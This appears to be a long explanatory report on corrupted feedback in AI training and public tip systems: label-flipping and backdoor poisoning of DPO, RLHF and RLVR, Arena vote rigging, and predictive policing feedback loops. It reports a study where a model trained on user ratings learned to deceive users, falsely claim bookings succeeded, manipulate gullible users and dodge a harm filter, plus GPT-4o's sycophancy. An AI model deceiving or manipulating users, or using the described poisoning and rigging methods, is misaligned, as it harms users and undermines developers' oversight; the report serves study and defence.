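Nika and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who can only flip existing labels. Yang and colleagues take it up for DPO, using the way a single comparison pulls on the scores. If the recorded winner leads by $d$ points, the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability $\sigma(d)$, and the comparison pulls the winner's score upward with strength $1-\sigma(d)$. After a flip, this pull disappears and the comparison pulls in the opposite direction with strength $\sigma(d)$. The total change is

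$$(1-\sigma(d)) + \sigma(d) = 1,$$

whatever the value of $d$. An attacker can therefore work out the effect of each flip before training begins. In the example of the small company, when the two answers have equal scores, each of the 80 accurate votes pulls with strength one half and the other 20 pull back equally hard. The net pull is 30, so 30 flips produce a tie and the 31st reverses the result.

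In a full model, each flipped label shifts training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, which depends on how the two answers differ. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose shifts together cancel the pull of the clean data at the target. This takes at least $\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert / 2\beta$ flips, where $\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert$ is the size of that pull and $\beta$ is the weight of DPO's divergence penalty, so the minimum rises as the clean data pull harder away from the attacker's goal.

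The attacker may also fail because no set of existing comparisons has shifts that add up correctly, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues designed two faster methods and tried them on a public data set, where success depended heavily on how the available shifts were arranged. They proved the fixed-shift result for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In an ordinary language model, the effect of a flip changes during training, which makes an attack harder to plan.

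### Does honest training remove the poison?

Some attacks try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether clean data protects against backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. It also cites a study of preference data in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked for every kind of harmful request.

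In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the training method makes a large difference. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first on examples of good answers and then on preference comparisons, using either DPO or a separate reward model. The first stage included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

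Clean preference training then brought this figure down to almost zero. Poisoning only the second stage gave mixed results. In the smallest model, flipping 2% of the DPO comparisons produced the backdoor every time, but flipping 5% of the reward model's comparisons did almost nothing. This goes against Nika and colleagues' analysis, in which DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because that analysis covers new comparisons designed by the attacker, while this experiment flipped labels in comparisons tied to a trigger.

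When the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor returned even in the models trained with a reward model. For DPO, about 22 poisoned refusals and poisoning of at most 1% of the comparisons brought the success rate close to 100%. Clean preference training had hidden the backdoor without removing it. A developer who tested the two data sets separately could have wrongly concluded that the reward model's comparisons were harmless and that preference training had neutralized the poisoned refusals.

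Clarke and colleagues describe a case in which adding clean data made poisoned data more effective. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on only the lists for Michael did not produce this effect.

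In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so nothing in the data indicates which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

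Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

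The experiments were consistent with this last point, since replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German. The main effect also appeared with bird names. With 600 obsolete bird names as poison, a model answered general questions in a nineteenth-century style 8% of the time, and adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 72%. However, Clarke and colleagues used small models that learned by imitating examples, and they did not test preference comparisons. Their result is therefore a reason to test suspicious feedback together with the rest of the data, but it is not evidence that honest votes strengthen false ones.

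Checking each label for correctness would not have exposed the number lists, because they were good answers to the prompts. More rounds of training on the same data do not necessarily weaken the effect of poisoning. *DPOison-VL* (2026) used DPO to train a small text-and-image model on poisoned preferences, and the model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80% of the time on one task. In a further test with 8% of the data poisoned, the effect on that task was strong after two rounds of training and had not faded after five.

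### Labels that models give to other models

Developers can spend less on human raters by training a small model on some of the raters' choices and having it label the remaining data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports that its version of this method, using human labels for 20% of a data set, produced a better model than standard DPO did using human labels for the whole set.

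Using fewer human labels also gives each one more influence. In that data set, 20% is about 34,000 comparisons, and the small model labels the other 136,000, or four for every human label. If the small model has learned a false preference, it is likely to repeat it wherever the subject comes up, and the larger model then trains on those labels. The repeated labels are not independent, but a developer who only counts labels would mistake them for broad agreement.

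Afzali and colleagues' method gives more weight to labels about which the small model is confident. If the scores of the two answers differ by $d$ points, the weight is

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This would help in the example of the small company. If the small model had learned exactly the scores that fit the votes, the inaccurate answer's lead of 90 to 80 would give its labels a weight of only 0.06. But the owner could cast 300 false votes instead of 70. The inaccurate answer would then lead by 320 to 80, and its labels would have a weight of 0.6, the same weight the accurate answer's labels would have had before the attack. The false votes would still be only 3% of the original data.

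### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards isn't open to these attacks on votes because it doesn't use votes. Instead, a program scores each answer, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running tests on code. Sanderson and colleagues left a common form of this training out of their experiments because it has no preference labels to corrupt.

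Using a program to check answers does not protect the rest of the training data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in models trained this way by adding about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data, without altering the program. The developer therefore still has to trust whoever supplies the problems. The program will also reward a wrong answer every time it matches a wrong reference solution, whereas human raters would at least sometimes disagree.

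Checkable rewards also don't help with questions such as whether a summary of a political dispute is fair. For those, the developer still needs human judgements or a model trained on them, and some raters have a strong interest in the result.

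## Do the people who rate AI answers misreport?

Poisoning experiments show what false votes could do to a model, but not how often people cast them. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly caught paid raters cutting corners, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a rater misreporting to steer a commercial chatbot. It may still have happened without becoming public, because developers publish little about their raters and would have few reasons to announce it.

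### Contractors, experts and users

Many paid raters work through contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which sell the raters' judgements to developers. As chatbots have improved, developers now need doctors, lawyers and programmers who can find mistakes that other people would miss. Pay varies widely. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, while Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. Ordinary users give feedback without pay when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers.

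Paying raters by the task rewards speed. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but careless raters still earn as much as careful ones, so somebody has to check the work. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still one of the more detailed accounts of how a developer checks raters' work. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and any two of them agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time.

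A rater who clicks at random agrees with other raters only half the time, so a supervisor who compares 50 of that rater's choices with other people's will usually notice. A rater with an agenda is much harder to spot. If a rater reverses every choice on one subject that makes up 1% of the work, and is honest about everything else, their agreement rate falls from 73% to about 72.5%, which no supervisor would notice.

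### Careless work and deliberate steering

In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and software that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their follow-up, published in a journal in 2025, estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half.

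Both studies measured writing. A worker who only picks the better of two answers leaves no text to examine, so nobody knows how many preference comparisons come from a chatbot. Software can also now do the whole task without a person. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI agent had completed online surveys and passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. His test showed that this is possible, but it didn't measure how many respondents are machines.

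In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported, citing internal documents, that spam (worthless submissions) had plagued Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024.

These workers wanted to be paid and had no apparent interest in what the model learned. This makes the damage less dangerous than sabotage, but the errors are not always random. If workers all ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their ratings will share its faults, such as a bias toward long answers.

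The closest well-known case of deliberate steering is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016 after users coordinated to make it produce racist messages. They did this through what they wrote to Tay, not by rating its answers. Nobody has documented a similar campaign through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or preference comparisons that train today's chatbots.

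### The flattering update of April 2025

Feedback can make a model worse even when nobody lies. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT‑4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

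Users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up may simply have liked it. OpenAI believes using this feedback, along with the update's other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the raters. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by

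$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times 2 = 1-3w.$$

At a weight of 30%, training still favours frankness. At 40% it favours flattery.

OpenAI does not attribute the problem to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's account does not measure how much each contributed.

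The tests before release could have caught the problem but did not. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it shared the weakness of the feedback used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' apparent approval.

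OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its later account, it added that it would block a release over such behaviour even if trials with users looked good.

### When the model influences its raters

The GPT‑4o users judged the answers they received. A model trained on their judgements could also learn to change what they know or do before they judge. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would learn to do this.

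They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. The researchers then trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations and began another round with the updated model. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
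|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking system had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user took the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

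Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the model gave users the bad answers they already wanted. In the other two settings, it distorted what users based their ratings on. A user who wrongly believes that a restaurant table is booked will sincerely approve of the answer. In another conversation, a transplant patient asked whether to skip a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ. The model encouraged the patient to skip it, and the patient came back delighted after a day without side effects, too soon to have discovered the harm.

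Here, the AI answer distorts the rating by influencing the person who judges it. This differs from the case of a prisoner who tells an inquisitor what he wants to hear, because the prisoner distorts his report to please the person receiving it.

Most real users would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy-style setting with only 2% of users susceptible. The model could read a short note about each user's history and character. After training, it behaved harmfully with the susceptible users and well with the rest. In one matched pair, a man named Mateo wrote that his temper was driving away his staff and his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the note described him as independent, but when the note described him as gullible, it told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

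Arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 0 for a good answer and 1 for a harmful one, while the rest give 1 for a good answer and −1 for a harmful one. A model that treats everybody well scores 0.98 on average, one that harms everybody scores −0.96, and one that harms only the susceptible users scores 1.00. Training therefore favours harming only the susceptible users, but this raises average satisfaction by only 0.02 over treating everybody well, so a developer watching the average would barely notice the difference.

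Two safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model, GPT‑4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking task it stopped the model from falsely claiming success. But the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. After one failed search for film festival tickets, it suggested that the user watch a trailer first to see whether the subtitles were tiring. The filter had trouble detecting this kind of harm, and real users might too.

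Standard tests also failed to detect the change. On one sycophancy test, where higher scores are worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users. A version with added safety examples scored 0.06, so a developer comparing the scores would have picked it as the safest of the three, although the additions had done little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations.

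The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. A note that calls someone gullible is also a clearer clue than most chatbots would have. In further tests where half the users were susceptible, the model could identify them from subtler differences, though in some cases less reliably. Paid raters would be harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. But it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in less serious tasks.

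They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest a connection but lack the evidence to establish one.

### Rigging a public ranking

How people might manipulate votes is easier to study on public leaderboards, because researchers can examine some of the votes. The best known leaderboard is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena uses a statistical model called Bradley-Terry to turn the votes into scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. Arena also gives developers conversation data from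 tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise it first. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that simple software could identify a model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models they tested. They then simulated an attacker who votes for the target model whenever it seems to appear and otherwise leaves without voting.

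| Model and its move in the simulated ranking | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT‑4o mini, 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Casting even this small number of votes takes many conversations, about 60 for each vote, because the target so seldom comes up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this by voting in every conversation. Suppose the target ranks just below model B. A vote for some third model against B lowers B's score, and enough such votes let the target overtake B even if the target appears in none of those conversations. In simulations that added votes to 1.7 million real ones, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve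 a model's rank. In one run, a small model called Phi-3-small climbed 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could lift many models by two or three places, and 10,000 could lift some by as many as 20. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so an attacker who still needed 2% would need about 100,000.

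This is far more than the hundreds in Min and colleagues' study. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of model. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model just below a tight cluster of rivals is the easiest to move, because a tiny gain in score can carry it past several of them. The top of a ranking can be fragile even without an attacker, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a few votes can change it. The number of votes needed to gain a place on the leaderboard therefore varies. All these figures come from simulations in which no live defence blocked the attacker.

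An attacker can distort model rankings even with honest votes, by choosing which comparisons to add. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the language in which each model did best against its rivals, then added more comparisons in that language. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, although every added vote was a copy of a real one. As few as 500 prompts could shift some rankings.

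### Who would rig the votes, and has anyone done it?

A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers. Developers can also raise their scores without manipulating votes, by testing several private versions of a model and publishing only the best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that this adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the benefit fades as new votes arrive. On the site's scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%, which is enough to matter between close rivals.

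Gamblers also have a motive to cast false votes. A betting market on which company would lead the text ranking at the end of 2025 attracted 12,396 traders and about $6 million in trades, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*. Bets were settled by the leaderboard at noon on 31 December, so a trader could profit from false votes even if Arena found and removed them the next day.

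Something like this may already have happened with music. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a company that sells bot protection, describes a song that briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. A betting market paid out on the result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but nobody has proved that a gambler was responsible for the artificial streams.

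The evidence of manipulation on Arena is no firmer, and no case has been publicly confirmed. In January 2025 Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. One forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes and won more than $10,000 on the outcome. The operators replied that their defences would defeat such an attack, but published no evidence that they had blocked this one.

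Huang and colleagues had warned the operators in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so the next month. The site already used bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it began adding logins and tests to tell people from machines. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records another filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users with statistically unusual patterns. Arena described those votes as arbitrary, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate manipulation. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. The bad votes Arena can detect were evidently not determining the rankings, though this is little evidence about the votes it cannot detect.

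Arena also found signs of carelessness among people who had come to the site to chat with one model and whom it had then asked to compare two. They tended to favour the answer on the left. In May 2026 Arena corrected for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the chance that the left-hand answer wins becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + b)}},$$

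where $b$ is the advantage of being on the left. If two models are equally good but the left-hand one wins 55% of the time, $b$ is 0.2, and the formula attributes the extra wins to position instead of quality. This works because Arena knows which answer was on the left. It has no comparable record of why someone voted.

Surge AI reviewed 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward bold headings, emojis and a confident tone over accuracy. But Surge sells the work of paid raters, so it benefits if people distrust unpaid ones. The figure is also surprisingly high, since random votes would have disagreed with Surge about half the time. Either the votes had almost no relation to the quality Surge had in mind, or the 500 it reviewed were not typical. Neither would show that the voters lied, because the site asks them which answer they prefer.

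Since June 2026 Arena has also run a separate ranking for models that carry out longer tasks. It takes account of what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. A user who downloads a finished report gives some evidence of its value without stating an opinion. People who know which actions Arena counts could fake these too, but that would take more effort than clicking on a preferred answer.

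## What happens when public tips feed government AI systems?

A false tip to a government agency can do more harm than a false vote on Arena, because it can bring officers to someone's door rather than lower a developer's ranking. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes tips from anyone by phone or web form. The government increased the tip line's staff and funding in June 2025, after an attack in Boulder, Colorado, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*.

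Since May 2025, ICE has used a language model to help analysts sort the web tips. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever language the tip is in, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. It does not score urgency, but the department expects staff to act sooner on tips in urgent categories, so the category can affect how long a tip waits.

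Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the tool, which runs on commercial language models that had no further training on agency data. A false tip therefore never becomes a training label and can't change how the model treats the next tip. It can still prompt the agency to act, which mainly harms the people named in the tip.

The department rates the tool "not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that, under federal rules, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must take extra precautions with such systems. Law-enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular one is not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the definition sets "a pretty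 high definitional bar".

The rating is defensible on a literal reading, because ICE's research specialists look people up in government databases before referring a lead to investigators. But specialists can check only the tips they get to, and the model influences which ones come first. The inventory gives outsiders little help in judging the risk, since Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields appeared to be empty.

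### What a summary could do to a malicious tip

The inventory contains no test of how the tool handles malicious tips, so its effect on them can only be inferred. Suppose a man writes that his former landlord, who kept his deposit, has strangers coming and going at night, and that a friend thinks they might be victims of trafficking. If the summary reads "possible human trafficking at a residential address", the tip looks stronger than it is, because the summary leaves out the deposit dispute and the fact that the suspicion is second-hand. A summary that mentioned both would make the tip look weaker. Analysts can still read the original, but one in a hurry may rely on the summary.

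The categories could also help people who lie, because a writer who knows which crimes count as urgent can get a false tip into an urgent category. Suppose ICE receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true and serious and 100 are malicious inventions about serious crimes. If the model puts 80% of both groups and 10% of the other 850 tips into urgent categories, the urgent pile contains 40 true and serious tips, 80 malicious ones and 85 others. True and serious tips rise from 5% of all tips to 20% of the urgent pile, which helps analysts find them, but malicious tips rise from 10% to 39%.

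The tip line has also worked on software to find links between tips, such as shared names or addresses, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI, Automation Improves ICE Call Center Efficiency*. The software might show that one person had sent ten tips about the same neighbour. But if that person gave a different name each time, it might instead make the tips look like they came from ten witnesses.

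### How many tips are useful?

There seems to be no public figure for how many of ICE's tips prove useful. In a recording prepared for callers, ICE (2011) warned that not all tips would lead to action and that it would not tell callers the status of their reports. In a story carried by McDowell News (2026), Reuters found that ICE had arrested more than 800 people after tips from airport security officials between the start of Donald Trump's second term and February 2026. Those tips came from officials rather than the public, and the success rate can't be calculated without the number of tips.

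Figures from other hotlines are easier to find. The Observer, a British newspaper, reported in 2016 that the Department for Work and Pensions had closed just over a million benefit-fraud cases between 2010 and 2015 that began with tips from the public. The department found no evidence of fraud, or not enough, in about 85% of them. The US government's *Child Maltreatment 2022* estimates that child-protection agencies received 4.3 million referrals that year and took up about half. Agencies identified about 559,000 victims among the 3.1 million children whose cases they took up, or 18%.

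These figures don't measure lying, because some true reports can't be proved, some callers are mistaken, and a low base rate raises the share of wrong reports, as in the earlier example of the town. Even so, tip line staff spend much of their time on cases that lead nowhere, which is similar to what the Gestapo's officers complained about.

### Predicting crime from victims' reports

Unlike ICE's tool, predictive policing software learns from the reports it receives. It forecasts where crime will concentrate, and the police send patrols to those hot spots. Critics have argued that software trained on arrests sends officers back to wherever they made arrests before. Some developers reply that they use victims' reports instead. Victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes known to police, and officers at the scene report only 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning,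 Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether relying on victims' reports solves the problem. It used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, covering the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and 13% to 33% of victims had gone to the police.

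The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates and then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data for each. For each of the next 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares (about 5.7% of the city) with the highest predicted crime. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

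The models resemble the software of PredPol, a large US vendor, and borrow from the study of earthquakes. The expected rate of crime at place $(x,y)$ and time $t$ is

$$\lambda(x,y,t) = \mu(x,y) + \sum_{k:\,t_k<t} g(t-t_k,\; x-x_k,\; y-y_k).$$

The first term is the background rate. Each earlier crime $k$ adds to that rate, like an earthquake that triggers aftershocks, and the added amount fades with time and distance. An unreported crime adds nothing to the sum, so the model also misses the later crimes it would have predicted from that one.

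| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share of victims who report | Expected reports per 1,000 residents | Lowest true crime rate in a predicted hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

The last column shows the average number of simulated crimes per square per day. With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. With only reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city, but the model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy it predicted 126.1% as many, or about 3.3 squares too many each day.

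Every report in this simulation was true, and police patrols added no crimes to the data. A residents' association could therefore attract more patrols with true reports alone, by persuading people to report every theft.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions by dividing them by each district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right level, but often put them in the wrong squares, because dividing zero reports by the reporting rate still gives zero. If ten crimes happen in a square and each victim has a 13% chance of reporting, there is about a one in four chance that nobody reports any of them. To fix this, the police would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

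The researchers generated the simulated crimes with the same kind of model they later used to predict them, which made the test favourable in one respect. A much simpler method, which averaged past crimes in each square, produced similar errors. But the survey was only a rough guide to where crimes happen, because people are often robbed outside their own district. The results also depend on how much reporting rates vary within a city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, applies one reporting rate to all neighbourhoods and acknowledges that different rates would affect its results.

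Poor or minority neighbourhoods do not always report less crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations of offender and victim race. A police force that guessed how to correct for differences in reporting could make its predictions worse.

### Calls about children

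Calls to a child-protection hotline can distort a risk score in the same way. Allegheny County's screening tool once used repeat calls as labels, and the political scientist Virginia Eubanks traced most of the racial gap there to the callers. Her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) cites county research in which people reported Black and biracial families 3.5 times as often as white families. Staff then chose to investigate 69% of the reports about Black and biracial families and 65% of those about white families.

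The county's switch to predicting removal from home makes a malicious call less likely to become a label, because investigators and a judge have to act before a child is removed. But these cases still usually begin with a report. If nobody calls about a child in danger, the data show no removal, and the model learns to rate similar families as safe.

Other records are missing for reasons unrelated to callers. US agencies can often see the medical history of a parent with public health insurance, but not of one with private insurance. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such gaps typically worsen disparities between groups. Standard methods for handling missing data mostly failed to help, partly because a blank can look like a real "no". The researchers' own methods had some success.

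Staff can correct some bad scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made Allegheny's tool display some wrong scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the family, including the call itself. This is some reason to hope that ICE's analysts would notice a misleading summary if they also read the tip.

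### From report to inspection to label

A single report can affect later decisions through a feedback loop. Someone reports a household, an inspector visits, the agency records a finding, and that finding becomes a training label for the model that chooses which households to inspect next.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 households on benefits, and 100 in each are committing fraud. People in North report 100 households and people in South report 20, all without knowing who is guilty. Inspectors visit every reported household and find 10 frauds in North and 2 in South. If the agency treats every household it didn't visit as honest, a model trained on its records will learn that fraud is five times as common in North, even though every fraud in those records is real. The agency then sends five times as many inspectors to North as to South and finds five times as much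 fraud there, which seems to confirm the model.

Training only on the inspected households would solve the problem here, because inspectors found fraud in 10% of them in both districts. This approach would fail if people in the two districts reported for different reasons. For example, if people in South reported only when they were fairly sure, and half of their 20 reports were right, the model would learn that fraud was five times as common in South as in the other district. The agency can find the true rates only by also inspecting households chosen at random, which means visiting many honest people nobody has accused.

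Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this general type to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and reported in 2023 that the city had trained it on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated. If a neighbour's tip led to one of those investigations, the neighbour's choice of whom to report also helped shape the model.

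The loop can also make an initial difference grow. In the simplest model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), a police force has one officer and two regions, A and B. Each day the officer goes to a region with a probability equal to its share of the crimes recorded so far, and discovers crime there at the region's true rate. If A's share of the records is $s$ and the true rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, A's expected share of newly recorded crimes is

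$$\frac{s\lambda_A}{s\lambda_A + (1-s)\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose region A has 60% of the crime and 60% of the initial records, so the first patrols are divided correctly. A then produces 69% of the new records, because it has both more crime and more patrols. Its share keeps growing until the officer almost never visits region B. If the two regions have equal crime but A starts with 60% of the records, 60% of the new records also come from A on average, so the data never correct the mistake.

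The strength of the loop depends on whether visits create new records. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh whose models could use types of emergency calls as well as past crimes. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, while 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. Arrests from those patrols therefore added very little to the data. Benefits inspections normally end with a finding, so the loop is a greater danger in welfare enforcement than in patrols meant to deter crime.

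### When people stay silent

People may also stop reporting because they distrust the authorities. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that reporting depends more on whether residents see the police as just than on whether they see them as effective. Hendrix cites a finding by Georgetown University researchers that ICE surveillance deters people from reporting crimes. A tip line for immigration enforcement could therefore bring in more reports about immigrants while the police receive fewer reports from them. Software trained on the police records would wrongly count this drop in reports as a drop in crime.

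The opposite mistake is possible when trust improves. If fairer treatment by the police makes victims more willing to report crimes, recorded crime can rise while actual crime stays the same. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, therefore counts crimes and reports separately.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas. This could help an agency decide where to look more closely, but an unusual pattern doesn't prove that crimes are missing from the records. If people in all the similar areas are also too afraid to report crimes, the areas' records will look consistent.

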